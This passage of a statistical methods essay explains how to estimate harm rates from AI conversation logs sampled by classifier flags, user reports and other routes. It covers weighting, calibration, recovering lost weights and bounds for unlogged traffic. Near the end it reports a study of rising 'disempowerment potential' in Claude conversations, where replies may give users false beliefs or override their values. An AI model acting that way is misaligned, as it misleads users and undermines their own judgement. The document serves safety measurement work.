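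This design greatly reduces the reading required. The log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.053, compared with 0.041 if people had read all one million conversations and 0.37 if they had read 12,470 chosen at random. King and Zeng recommended the approach for research on war in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), where only 1,042 of 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries recorded a war. They advise collecting every event, then usually no more than two to five times as many non-events, because each further non-event adds less information.

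Their version of the correction does not require π₁ and π₀. If τ is the share of harmful conversations in the log and ȳ their share in the sample, the amount to subtract is

log[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ].

In the example this is log(399.8 × 0.2501), which is again 4.605. According to King and Zeng, epidemiologists usually credit the result to Prentice and Pyke (1979). Economists credit it to Manski and Lerman (1977), who credited an unpublished comment by Daniel McFadden.

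Manski and Lerman also proposed the weighted alternative. The team gives each harmful conversation a weight of 1 and each harmless one a weight of 100, so it needs no intercept correction. When fiction is the only feature, both methods give exactly the same odds ratio. With more features, the unweighted fit is usually more precise. Lumley and Scott reanalysed a French study of oesophageal cancer and found that weighting increased the variance of the alcohol and tobacco coefficients by about 50% when the model used exact consumption, but made little or no difference when it used broad categories.

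### When the slopes need weights

The slope result requires selection to depend on the outcome alone. The medical example breaks this condition because the developer sampled by flag and the classifier detected some kinds of harm better than others. Harmful medical conversations had an average inclusion probability of 8%, compared with 18% for harmful conversations on other topics. Subtracting a single number from the intercept cannot correct for this difference.

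King and Zeng describe the same mistake in medicine. A researcher compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients were selected for having cancer, but also for seeking care and getting the right tests, so anything related to seeking care or getting tested will look like a cause of cancer. A developer has the same problem if it compares harmful conversations that users reported with a random sample of harmless ones. Features that make users more likely to report a conversation will look like causes of harm.

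The model also has to be right for the weights to be unnecessary. Suppose another log holds 900,000 short conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful, plus 90,000 medium and 10,000 long ones, of which 1% are harmful. The odds of harm rise about tenfold from short to medium and stay the same from medium to long. An analyst codes length as 0, 1 or 2 and fits a single slope, which assumes that each step multiplies the odds by the same factor. Fitted to the whole log, the model estimates that factor as 4.9. Fitted without weights to all the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones, it estimates 6.9, because long conversations have less influence on the fit. Weighting would bring the estimate back to about 4.9.

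Neither number describes this log well, and a separate coefficient for each length would be better. But 4.9 at least summarizes the log, whereas 6.9 also depends on how many harmless conversations the team chose to read. This is why King and Zeng prefer the intercept correction when researchers are confident in their model and weighting when they are not. They add that weighting needs robust (sandwich) standard errors, because the usual ones were badly biased in their simulations.

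The result is also specific to logistic regression. Outcome-based sampling generally biases both the slopes and the intercept of a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with a very similar one based on the normal distribution.

Even a correct logistic model gives slightly biased coefficients when there are very few harmful cases. King and Zeng derive a rough formula for the bias in the intercept of a simple model. For 4,000 random labels with ten harmful cases, the intercept would be about 0.05 too low on average. Its standard error would be about 0.32, so for most harm measurements the random error from having few cases is a bigger problem than the bias.

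### Weighting the data or modelling the selection

Statisticians agree that a plain rate from a flagged sample needs weights, but they have argued for decades about whether regressions do. If a model has the right form and includes every variable that affects selection, its coefficients are correct without weights, and weighting only adds noise.

In *The Role of Sampling Weights When Modeling Survey Data* (1993), Pfeffermann reviewed the debate and concluded that weights can be used both to test for and to protect against informative selection and a wrong model. Lumley and Scott used an American health survey to show that this protection can reduce precision. In a model of high blood pressure, weighted and unweighted coefficients were mostly similar, but the weighted ones had larger standard errors, sometimes twice as large. In a model of salt intake, the coefficients differed. Below age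 50, sodium intake rose by 0.22 grams a day per decade of age with weights and 0.34 grams without. Lumley and Scott judged the unweighted approach reasonable for blood pressure and the weighted one better for salt.

*Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) opens with the sentence "Survey weighting is a mess." Gelman objected that analysts make many arbitrary choices when constructing weights, that standard errors are hard to calculate, and that it is often unclear how to use weights for anything beyond simple averages. He preferred to put every variable that affects selection into a regression, predict the outcome for each type of person, and weight the predictions by known population counts (post-stratification). For small groups he recommended hierarchical models, which pull estimates based on little data towards the general pattern.

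Gelman's own example shows that modelling can also go wrong. He estimated the increase in the share of adults in good health between two surveys of New York. The estimate was 3.4 percentage points using weighted averages and 6.6 points using a regression that controlled for the weighting variables. The regression estimate had the smaller standard error (1.4 points against 2.4), but he found the weighted estimate more believable.

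The journal published several replies. One *Comment* (2007) pointed out that weighted score equations do extend weights to regression coefficients. Another *Comment* (2007) denied that weighting was a mess but agreed that "many people ask too much of the weights". In his *Rejoinder* (2007), Gelman conceded that regression modelling is also a mess, but said he was comfortable with it and could extend it to small groups.

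Some of his complaints apply less to conversation logs, because a developer's code sets the inclusion probabilities, whereas pollsters build their weights partly from guesses about who refuses to answer. Modelling the selection is also difficult with flagged samples. Suppose the developer adds the flag to its regression of harm on topic and lets the effect of topic differ between flagged and unflagged conversations. The odds ratio for medical conversations is then 1.0 among flagged conversations and 13.3 among unflagged ones. Both figures are correct, and the second usefully points to a possible problem with the classifier, but neither is the 2.2 that the developer wanted.

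Post-stratification can recover that figure. In the log, 1% of medical conversations are flagged, with a harm rate of 20%, and 99% are unflagged, with a rate of 0.298%. The overall rate for medical conversations is therefore 0.495%, and the same calculation gives 0.222% for other topics. With so few groups, weighting gives the same answer. Modelling becomes more useful when there are many small groups, such as rare languages. But the developer then needs to know how many flagged and unflagged conversations the whole log holds for each combination of topic and language, whereas weighting needs only the labelled sample and its weights.

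Solon, Haider and Wooldridge, in *What Are We Weighting For?* (2013; journal version 2015), argue that confusion about weighting comes from not saying what the weights are for. They say researchers describing a population should weight whenever the sample does not represent it. For example, an American household survey deliberately oversampled poor families, and its unweighted poverty rate for 1967 was 26%. Weighting lowered the rate to 12%, close to the official 13%. In a regression comparing male household heads with the same education and potential work experience, weighting also raised Black men's estimated earnings from 71% to 77% of white men's.

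Solon and colleagues recommend weighting estimates of causal effects when selection depends on the outcome even after accounting for the explanatory variables. If selection depends only on those variables, the unweighted fit may be more precise. They advise reporting both weighted and unweighted estimates, because a large gap between them suggests that the model is wrong or that the researcher has misunderstood the sampling.

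They also warn that weighting does not correctly average effects that differ between groups. Suppose reviewers score the severity of each conversation, and each extra turn adds 1 point in language A and 3 points in language B. Language B has 20% of the traffic, so the average effect is 1.4 points. If conversation length has four times the variance in language B, a weighted linear regression that fits a single effect for both languages gives 2.0 points, because conversations with extreme lengths have more influence on the slope. Estimating a separate effect for each language fixes this.

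Most questions about a harm log are descriptive, such as which topics have the highest harm rates, so weighting is the natural default. A developer can still avoid some of the noise that weighting adds. Suppose its weights combine language quotas with oversampling of flagged conversations, and its regression includes language. If the model is right, differences in weight between languages add noise without correcting any bias. Dividing each weight by the average weight for its language removes these differences and keeps the correction for oversampling. Lumley and Scott recommend calling the results *stabilised weights*. If the model is wrong, stabilised weights can introduce bias that the original weights would have avoided.

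### A likelihood for the sample

Pfeffermann, Krieger and Rinott (1998), in *Parametric Distributions of Complex Survey Data Under Informative Probability Sampling*, took a different approach. They left the data unweighted and worked out what distribution the outcomes should have in the sample, given how the sampler selected them. In the notation of Sverchkov and Pfeffermann (2004), in *Prediction of Finite Population Totals Based on the Sample Distribution*, the *sample distribution* is

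f_s(y | x) = P(R = 1 | y, x) × f_p(y | x) / P(R = 1 | x),

where f_p is the distribution in the population and R is 1 for sampled units. The analyst chooses the coefficients of f_p that make the sampled outcomes most probable under f_s. Pfeffermann and colleagues showed that, under common sampling methods, independent outcomes in a large population remain nearly independent in the sample, so ordinary likelihood methods work.

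For logistic regression, this generalises the intercept correction. The log odds in the sample exceed those in the log by

log(average π of harmful units with features x / average π of harmless units with features x).

If selection depends only on the outcome, this correction is the same for every x. In the medical example, harmful conversations were about 23 times as likely as harmless ones to enter the sample, and for other topics they were about 50 times as likely. Each topic therefore needs its own correction, log 23 or log 50. Applying both changes the odds ratio from the raw 1.0 to the true 2.2.

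The analyst can estimate these averages from the sample. For a given type of unit, Sverchkov and Pfeffermann give the average inclusion probability in the population as one divided by the average weight in the sample. The expected sample has 40 harmful medical conversations with a weight of 5 and about 0.6 with a weight of 495. Their average weight is 12.2, so their average inclusion probability is 1/12.2, or 8.2%.

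With only two topics, this gives the same answer as weighting. With many features, the analyst has to fit a second model for how the weights depend on the outcome and features. Smoothing the weights this way can make the coefficients more precise, but both models then have to be right. In a harm sample, the second model would depend heavily on a handful of harmful unflagged conversations, which makes it hard to check.

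### Weighted posteriors

Bayesian analysts multiply a prior distribution by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution for the coefficients. Savitsky and Toth, in *Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling* (2015; journal version 2016), replaced the likelihood with a weighted one:

posterior ∝ prior × product of f(yᵢ)^w̃ᵢ over the sampled units.

The weights w̃ᵢ are proportional to 1/πᵢ and add up to the number of sampled units, n. In the million-conversation week, the weight of 5 becomes 0.02 and the weight of 495 becomes 1.98. The expected 401 harmful cases count as 400 × 0.02 + 1 × 1.98 = 9.98 cases out of 4,000. With a prior that treats every harm rate as equally likely, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0.14% to 0.46%. The original weights would again make this interval far too narrow.

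The method works with any model the analyst can write down, including hierarchical models for small groups, and requires only the sampled data and their weights. Savitsky and Toth proved that the posterior converges to the true distribution as the population and sample grow. The proof assumes that the model family includes the true distribution, and that the inclusion probabilities of units and pairs of units are known and meet certain conditions.

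This guarantee covers only where the posterior ends up, so its width can still be wrong. The width is calculated as if the 4,000 labels were a simple random sample, but the even split between flagged and unflagged conversations made them as precise as about 9,800 random labels, so the interval is too wide. With many turns from each user, the interval would instead be too narrow. *Fully Bayesian Estimation under Dependent and Informative Cluster Sampling* (2021) describes a remedy by Williams and Savitsky, which adjusts the simulated draws from the posterior until their spread matches the sandwich variance.

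*Fully Bayesian Estimation Under Informative Sampling* (2017) models the outcomes and inclusion probabilities together instead of plugging in the weights, and found this more efficient than the weighted posterior when selection was informative. This requires another model, which could be wrong. In the million-conversation week, where π takes only two values, that model would have to describe how often the classifier flags harmful and harmless conversations of each kind.

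## Recovering weights that were not recorded

Weighted rates and weighted regressions both need an inclusion probability for every labelled conversation. A team may have the labels but not the probabilities, for example because someone exported only the text and the reviewers' verdicts. How much it can recover depends on which other records survive. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it, apart from sampling error.

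| What survives | Method | What makes the harm rate identified |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion probabilities | Horvitz-Thompson or Hájek | The probabilities are correct, and every logged unit had a chance of selection |
| The sampling rule, its inputs and any threshold | Recompute the probabilities | The code ran as written |
| The number of logged units in each group | Post-stratification or calibration | Within each group, selection was unrelated to harm |
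| A uniform sample of the log, with the same features as the labelled sample | Estimate the probabilities | Among units with the same features, selection was unrelated to harm |
| No record of something that affected selection and is related to harm | Model the selection | Only further assumptions, which the labels cannot confirm |

### Stored and recomputed probabilities

A team that stored the probabilities only has to check them. The design weights should add up to roughly the number of conversations in the log, and checking this group by group is safer. Suppose the labelling queue in the million-conversation week silently dropped half of the flagged conversations. The recorded weights would add up to 995,000, which is close enough to a million to pass the check. But the weights of the flagged conversations would add up to only 5,000, while the log holds 10,000 flagged conversations.

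If the team kept the sampling rule and its inputs, it can recompute the selection probabilities. In the Pinterest system that Dobi and colleagues describe, an item's selection probability π is about 1 − exp(−wτ), where w is the item's sampling weight and τ is the threshold from the draw. If only τ is missing, the team can solve for the value that makes these probabilities, summed over the whole log, equal the sample size.

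The scores must be the ones the sampler used. Suppose τ was 1 and a conversation's sampling weight was its risk score, 0.02, so its design weight is about 50. If a retrained classifier now scores it 0.2, using the new score would give a weight of 5.5, and the conversation would count for about a ninth of what it should.

If a sampling rule is too complicated to derive a formula for π, the team can rerun the sampling code on the archived log with new random numbers and count how often each conversation enters the sample. For a conversation with a true π of 1/495, 100,000 reruns would select it about 202 times, enough to estimate π to within about 7%.

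### Several routes into the review queue

Many review queues have more than one entrance. Suppose a team draws each flagged conversation with probability 20%, each reported one with probability 50%, and every conversation in the log, whatever its status, with probability 0.1%. If the draws are independent, they combine in the same way as separate samples for different harms:

π = 1 − (1 − π_flag)(1 − π_report)(1 − π_random).

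A route that is closed to a conversation has a probability of zero.

| Conversation | Chance that every route misses it | π | Design weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged nor reported | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Flagged only | 0.8 × 0.999 | 20.1% | 4.98 |
| Reported only | 0.5 × 0.999 | 50.1% | 2.00 |
| Flagged and reported | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.999 | 60.0% | 1.67 |

Weighting each conversation by the route that happened to pick it would overcount some flagged conversations. A flagged conversation that came in through the random route would get a weight of 1,000. This happens to fewer than one in a thousand flagged conversations, but the weight is so large that each harmful conversation that was flagged but not reported would count, on average, as 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.8 conversations instead of one.

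To avoid this, the team needs a record of every route by which each labelled conversation could have entered the sample. A report that arrived after the draw doesn't count, because the conversation couldn't have been selected through the report route at the time of the draw.

The formula fails if the routes aren't independent. Programmers often turn a conversation's ID into a fixed pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and select the conversation if the number is below a cutoff. If the flag and report routes use the same number, every conversation that passes the 20% cutoff also passes the 50% one, so a conversation that is both flagged and reported has a 50% chance of selection, not 60%. Limited queue space causes a different problem, because a week with many reports leaves less room for randomly drawn conversations. Rerunning the selection code accounts for both problems.

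The chances of passing successive steps multiply instead, as in two-stage sampling. *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* (Elliott and Valliant, 2017) breaks down a person's chance of answering an online survey into the chances of having internet access, volunteering for the panel, being picked from it and responding. Likewise, if a team draws a random 20% of flagged conversations and reviewers read a random 90% of those, each flagged conversation's π is 18%.

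### When only group totals survive

Suppose the team has lost the sampling code, but each label still shows whether the conversation was flagged, and an old dashboard gives the number of flagged and unflagged conversations that week. The team can then post-stratify by giving every labelled conversation in group h the weight N_h/n_h, the group's size in the log divided by its number of labels. In the million-conversation week, this again gives weights of 5 and 495. Holt and Smith argued in 1979 that analysts should judge the precision of such an estimate using the number of labels each group actually received, not the numbers it might have received.

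Post-stratification assumes that selection within each group was unrelated to harm. For unfinished reviews, Liu expects it to be more robust than plain inverse-probability weighting even where this assumption fails.

Sometimes the team knows the totals for two features separately but not for their combinations. *Raking* handles this by scaling the sample's weights to match one set of totals, then the other, and repeating until both fit. Suppose the log holds 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10,000 were flagged and 900,000 are in English. The team has 3,578 labels and doesn't know how many flagged conversations were in English.

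| | Flagged, English | Flagged, other | Unflagged, English | Unflagged, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 700 | 1,500 | 893 | 485 |
| Estimate after one round | 4,442 | 1,919 | 895,558 | 98,081 |
| Estimate after two rounds | 6,988 | 2,995 | 893,012 | 97,005 |
| True number in the log | 7,000 | 3,000 | 893,000 | 97,000 |

Two rounds are nearly enough to recover the true weights of 10, 2, 1,000 and 200. Raking works here because flagged conversations were 100 times as likely to be selected as unflagged ones in every language, and conversations in other languages were five times as likely to be selected as English ones, whether or not they were flagged. If the team had taken 1,000 conversations from each of the four groups, the probabilities would not follow this pattern, and raking would estimate that the log held 1,000 flagged conversations in other languages, a third of the true number.

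Post-stratification and raking are both forms of *calibration*, which Deville and Särndal (1990) set out in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, a report that led to a well-known journal article in 1992. The analyst starts with design weights dᵢ and looks for new weights wᵢ that are as close to them as possible while satisfying

sum of wᵢxᵢ over the sample = sum of xᵢ over the whole log.

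Here xᵢ can be any feature whose total the analyst knows, such as whether a conversation was flagged or how many turns it had. If closeness means a small sum of (wᵢ − dᵢ)²/dᵢ, the solution is

wᵢ = dᵢ(1 + λxᵢ),

with λ chosen to make the totals match. (With several features, each has its own λ.) This version can produce negative weights. Raking corresponds to wᵢ = dᵢ exp(λxᵢ), which is always positive but can be extremely large, and other versions keep the weights within limits that the analyst sets. Deville and Särndal proved that all these versions give nearly the same estimate in large samples, so an analyst can choose the one with the most sensible weights.

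Zhang's *Post-stratification and calibration* describes calibration as a relaxed form of post-stratification. This relaxation helps when some groups are tiny. Post-stratification produces no estimate if a group contains no labels, but raking on the separate totals usually still works.

Deville and Särndal's proofs assume correct design weights, but a team that has lost those weights has to start from equal ones. Calibration will still make the known totals match. The accuracy of the estimated harm rate depends on whether those totals capture the factors that drove selection.

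### A lost report field

Suppose that in the million-conversation week, users had reported 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged conversations, and that 60% of the reported conversations were harmful, compared with 10% of the other 8,000. Reviewers took 1,000 conversations from each of these two groups and 2,000 from the unflagged conversations. The team later lost the field that showed which conversations users had reported.

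| | Flagged and reported | Flagged, not reported | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the log | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful conversations in the log | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Conversations labelled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful cases expected among the labels | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| Correct design weight | 2 | 8 | |
| Weight based on the flag alone | 5 | 5 | |
| Estimated harmful conversations, flag alone | 3,000 | 500 | 3,500 |

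Adding the 495 harmful unflagged conversations brings the estimate to 3,995, or 0.40%, when the true rate is 0.25%. The mistake would not show in the spreadsheet, because the weights add up to exactly 1,000,000 and both group totals match the log.

If somebody remembers the design but not which labels belong to which group, the team can still put limits on the rate. If all 700 harmful flagged cases came from reported conversations, they would represent 1,400 conversations, and if none did, they would represent 5,600. With the unflagged group included, the harm rate is between 0.19% and 0.61%, before allowing for sampling error. If the team assumes that reported conversations were at least as likely to be harmful as unreported ones, the upper limit falls to 0.40%, which is the estimate based on the flag alone.

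### Estimating the probabilities from a reference sample

Even if nobody knows how reviewers chose the labelled conversations, the team can compare those conversations with the traffic they came from. To do this, the team needs a *reference sample* drawn from the same log with known selection probabilities. It must contain the same features, such as the flag, any user report, language and length, but it can be large because it needs no harm labels. If the whole log is still available with these features, it can serve as the reference sample.

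*Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) assumes that selection is unrelated to the outcome among units with the same features x, that every unit had some chance of selection, and that one unit's selection does not affect another's, given their features.

They then fit a model π(x), usually a logistic regression, for the probability that a unit entered the labelled sample. With features for the whole log, the log-likelihood would add log π(x) for every labelled unit and log(1 − π(x)) for every other unit. This equals a sum over the labelled units plus a sum over the whole log, and the reference sample can estimate the second sum by Horvitz-Thompson weighting:

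sum of log[π(xᵢ)/(1 − π(xᵢ))] over the labelled sample + sum of dᵢ log(1 − π(xᵢ)) over the reference sample,

where dᵢ is a reference unit's design weight. The estimated probabilities then take the place of π in the Horvitz-Thompson or Hájek formula.

Suppose the team in the last example still has the report field but has lost the group totals and all record of the sampling. A uniform reference sample of 10,000 conversations, each with a weight of 100, would contain about 20 that were flagged and reported, 80 that were flagged but not reported, and 9,900 that were unflagged. The team would estimate that the log held 20 × 100 = 2,000 flagged and reported conversations. It labelled 1,000 of them, so π is 1/2 and the weight is 2. By the same method, the weight is 8 for conversations that were flagged but not reported and 495 for unflagged ones, and the harm rate is again 0.25%.

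A real reference sample might contain 15 or 25 flagged and reported conversations instead of 20. This uncertainty raises the standard error of the harm rate from 0.050 to about 0.058 percentage points. With 100,000 reference conversations, the increase would be negligible. Elliott and Valliant recommend a bootstrap that re-estimates the weights in every resample, so that the standard error includes this uncertainty.

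A common shortcut is to pool the two samples, fit a model for which sample each unit came from, and use the fitted probability as if it were π. Chen and colleagues point out that this is biased. In the example, the pooled data contain 1,000 labelled and 20 reference conversations that were flagged and reported, so the shortcut gives this group a probability of 1,000/1,020, or 98%. It gives the other two groups 93% and 17%. The Hájek rate with these probabilities is 5.2%, about twenty times the true rate.

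Elliott and Valliant show how to use the pooled model correctly. The weight should be proportional to

(reference design weight) × P(reference sample | x) / P(labelled sample | x).

For flagged and reported conversations this is 100 × 20/1,000 = 2, which is correct. The derivation assumes that both samples are small parts of the population, so that few units are in both.

### Doubly robust estimation

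The team could also ignore how the labelled sample arose and model the outcome instead. It would fit a model m(x) for the probability of harm to the labelled conversations, predict harm for every reference conversation, and take the weighted average. This works if the outcome model is right, while weighting works if the selection model is right. Chen and colleagues combine the two in a *doubly robust* estimator:

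(1/N) × sum of (yᵢ − m(xᵢ))/π(xᵢ) over the labelled sample + (1/N) × sum of dᵢm(xᵢ) over the reference sample.

The second part is the average prediction, and the first corrects it using the prediction errors on the labelled conversations. If the selection probabilities are right, the correction makes up for bad predictions, as in Basu's method of guessing every outcome before the draw. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero whatever weights the team uses. In large samples, the estimate is therefore right if either the selection probabilities or the predictions are right.

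The lost weights illustrate this. Suppose each model either includes the report field or leaves it out:

| Selection model | Outcome model | Average prediction | Correction | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes reports | Includes reports | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% |
| Includes reports | Omits reports | 0.40% | −0.15 points | 0.25% |
| Omits reports | Includes reports | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% |
| Omits reports | Omits reports | 0.40% | 0 | 0.40% |

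Chen and colleagues tested the first three situations in simulations by leaving one of four features out of either model. Weighting alone failed when the selection model was wrong, and prediction alone failed when the outcome model was wrong. The doubly robust estimator did well in all three. However, when the selection model was wrong, the usual formula underestimated its standard error, so the confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should have. A more complicated variance formula reduced the problem.

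Double robustness protects a team that has the right features but uses one of them badly. If nobody recorded the reports, both models must omit them, as in the last row of the table. Elliott and Valliant cite a review of 19 studies that gave the same questionnaire to a random sample and to online volunteers. Only one study found consistently equivalent results, and weighting generally did little to reduce the differences. The volunteers presumably differed from the random sample in ways that the recorded features did not capture.

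Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023), in *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches*, survey many ways to estimate the selection probabilities, but a better algorithm cannot replace a missing feature. Labels for the reference sample are more useful. They give a second estimate of the harm rate that doesn't depend on either model. Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data*, show how to average the two estimates, giving each a weight that depends on their variances and on the covariance between them. (The two are related because both use the reference sample's features.)

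They also discuss testing whether the estimates agree before combining them, but this test is weak for rare harms. With the report field missing, a test with 10,000 labelled reference conversations would detect the difference between 0.40% and 0.25% only a little more than half the time.

### When selection depended on harm in ways nobody recorded

Consider again the 2,000 flagged conversations in the spreadsheet with no report field, of which 700 were harmful. Let φ be the number of times more likely a harmful flagged conversation was to be selected than a harmless one. Dividing the odds of harm in the sample by φ gives the odds in the log, so the true share of flagged conversations that are harmful is

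700 / (700 + φ × 1,300).

| φ | Harmful share of flagged conversations | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.9% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 35.0% | 0.40% |
| 2.15 (the true value) | 20.0% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 11.9% | 0.17% |

All four rows fit the labels equally well, so the harm rate is not identified, and more labels chosen in the same way would not help. The intercept correction for logistic regression uses the same ratio but takes it from the sampling design, and here the ratio is unknown. The team can still publish a table like this one and argue about which values of φ are plausible.

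Getting a single answer requires more assumptions about the selection. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) uses a logistic model in which the chance of selection depends on the features and, through an extra term γy, on the outcome y. If γ is zero, selection depends only on the features. If it isn't, the method relies on the assumed form of this model and of another model for the outcomes in the sample.

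A simple example shows where the information comes from. Suppose a team has 600 harmful and 850 harmless labels from 8,000 flagged conversations in English, and 400 harmful and 150 harmless labels from 2,000 in other languages. It assumes that selection depended on harm but not on language. Every harmful label then has the same weight a, every harmless one has the same weight b, and the totals must match:

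600a + 850b = 8,000

400a + 150b = 2,000.

The solution is a = 2 and b = 8, so 2,000 of the 10,000 flagged conversations were harmful. If reviewers also favoured certain languages, the equations would generally still have a solution, but it would be wrong. The team cannot check the assumption because it needs both equations to solve for the two unknowns.

If the log still exists, labelling 200 flagged conversations drawn at random from it would be much better for estimating the harm rate than using the 2,000 labels whose selection nobody can reconstruct. The new labels would give the harm rate among flagged conversations with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, easily enough to tell 20% from 35%. Combined with the unflagged labels, they would give an overall rate with a standard error of about 0.057 percentage points.

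### Feedback on Claude, 2024 to 2025

Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for a trend in *disempowerment potential*, their term for the risk that a conversation gives the user false beliefs, replaces the user's own value judgements, or leads the user to act against their values. Because of Anthropic's retention rules, they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these, stratified by month, from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025.

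The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The sharp rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. However, the share continued to rise gradually over several months, which suggests that the new models do not fully explain the increase.

Some of the increase occurred because the six topics with the highest rates became more common. Post-stratifying by topic would remove this part of the increase but not the whole trend, because the rates also rose within those topics.

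The researchers could not separate a change in conversations from a change in who gives feedback and why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or more vulnerable users may have started to rate conversations. As models improved, people may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about, so a larger share of the feedback would be about other things. Anthropic adds in its summary that people probably tend to rate conversations that were notably good or bad.

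Fewer complaints about basic mistakes could by themselves cause a large increase in the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential. Suppose 1% of all conversations have disempowerment potential throughout the period, and users always rate 1% of those. They rate 0.5% of other conversations at first, but only 0.25% a year later because the model makes fewer basic mistakes. The share among rated conversations would rise from 2.0% to 3.9%, while the share among all conversations stayed at 1%.

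The decision to rate a conversation may also depend on the outcome itself. Conversations with disempowerment potential got a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average, so users seem to react to them differently. Comparing the feedback from December 2025 with the study's random sample from that month would show how much the feedback over-represented these conversations at that time. Estimating a trend would also require knowing how much it over-represented them a year earlier, which this comparison would not show.

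### What a log should store

Most of these problems disappear if the sampling code writes a few extra fields when it draws the sample.

| Record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Combined inclusion probability of each sampled unit | Weighted rates and regressions |
| Every route open to the unit at the draw, and that route's probability | Checking the combined probability |
| Risk score and classifier version at the time of the draw | Recomputing probabilities after retraining |
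| Stratum and a pseudonymous user code | Standard errors that reflect the design |
| Units drawn but never labelled, with the reason | Correcting for unfinished reviews |
| Code version, settings, random seed and threshold for each draw | Rerunning the draw |
| Number of logged units for each combination of flag, report, language and product | Post-stratification |

When the classifier changes, the team should keep the old scores and flags. It should also count combinations of features, not just each feature separately, since a later analyst would otherwise have to rely on raking.

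None of these records contains conversation text, so a developer may be able to keep them after deleting the conversations. Small groups and user codes can still identify people, so the developer may need to merge rare categories or limit access.

It is also worth drawing a small uniform sample every month, having a judge label it before the retention period ends, and keeping only the labels, features and weights. If Anthropic had done this from late 2024, Sharma and colleagues could have measured the trend without relying on people who chose to give feedback. A judge cannot label text that has been deleted, so the stored labels would cover only the harms the developer had defined before deletion.

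## Traffic that could never be sampled

Every method so far requires that each conversation had some chance of being selected. A team can sometimes estimate that probability when it is unknown but positive. If it is zero, the design weight is 1/0, which is undefined, and nothing in the sample can represent the missing conversation.

Suppose the log of one million conversations holds only 80% of the week's traffic, because users had another 250,000 conversations in a private mode that saves no text. The log would be the same whether all of those were harmless or all were harmful. The sampling code would draw the same samples with the same probabilities, and reviewers would give them the same labels. Any estimate based on those labels would also be the same, so it can't be right in both cases.

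The gap is easy to overlook because the design weights add up to one million, which matches the log, and the Hájek estimator gives a plausible rate of 0.25%. An analyst who knows about the private conversations might multiply every weight by 1.25 to reach the full 1,250,000. The rate would still be 0.25%, because this amounts to assuming that private conversations are harmful as often as logged ones.

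### Bounds on the overall rate

Let u be the share of traffic that had no chance of selection. Write r_c for the harm rate in the covered part and r_u for the rate in the uncovered part. The overall rate is

r = (1 − u) × r_c + u × r_u.

Weighting estimates r_c. The developer can often count u even if it keeps no text, because it needs usage figures to run and bill the service. (The count must use the same unit as the harm rate, since 20% of conversations may be a very different share of turns.) That leaves r_u, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, so

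(1 − u) × r_c ≤ r ≤ (1 − u) × r_c + u.

With 20% of traffic uncovered and a harmful-output rate of 0.25% in the covered traffic, the lower bound is 0.8 × 0.25% = 0.2%, and the upper bound is 0.2% + 20% = 20.2%. The distance between the bounds is always u, the uncovered share, so they would still be 20 percentage points apart even if reviewers read the entire log without a mistake.

Narrower bounds require an assumption about r_u. If the uncovered rate is at most k times the covered one, the upper bound becomes

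r_c × (1 + u(k − 1)).

For k = 5 this is 0.25% × 1.8 = 0.45%. The table gives the upper bound for other values, again with a covered rate of 0.25%.

| Assumed limit on the uncovered rate | 5% uncovered | 20% uncovered | 50% uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the covered rate | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Twice the covered rate | 0.26% | 0.30% | 0.38% |
| Five times | 0.30% | 0.45% | 0.75% |
| Twenty times | 0.49% | 1.20% | 2.63% |
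| None | 5.24% | 20.2% | 50.1% |

Sampling error widens the bounds further. The gamma interval for the covered rate ran from 0.16% to 0.45% when the sample contained one harmful unflagged conversation. If 20% of traffic is uncovered and its harmful rate is at most five times the covered rate, the overall rate could be from 0.13% to 0.81%.

Changes in coverage can also distort trends. Suppose the log holds 800,000 conversations one week, 2,000 of them harmful. The next week, users have the same conversations but hold 10,000 of them, including 500 harmful ones, in the private mode. The harmful share of logged conversations falls from 0.25% to 0.19%, although the model hasn't changed.

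### Who can justify a limit on the uncovered rate

The labelled sample provides no evidence for a limit of five rather than two or fifty. That evidence has to come from the uncovered traffic or from traffic that closely resembles it, and the developer or its business customers have most of it.

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers whose prompts and replies it does not store. Suppose the classifier flags 3% of the uncovered conversations, compared with 1% of the covered ones. If 20% of flagged conversations and 0.05% of unflagged ones are harmful, as in the covered traffic, the uncovered rate is 0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.05% = 0.65%, or 2.6 times the covered rate. The overall rate would be 0.33%. These estimates assume that the classifier works equally well on covered and uncovered traffic, which is doubtful if one consists of personal chats and the other of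 automated coding.

Logged conversations from users who later switched to a private mode can help set a limit on the harm rate in private traffic. If those conversations had twice the usual harm rate, a limit of two or three times the usual rate is easier to defend. That limit could still be too low, because people may switch just when they are about to discuss something different.

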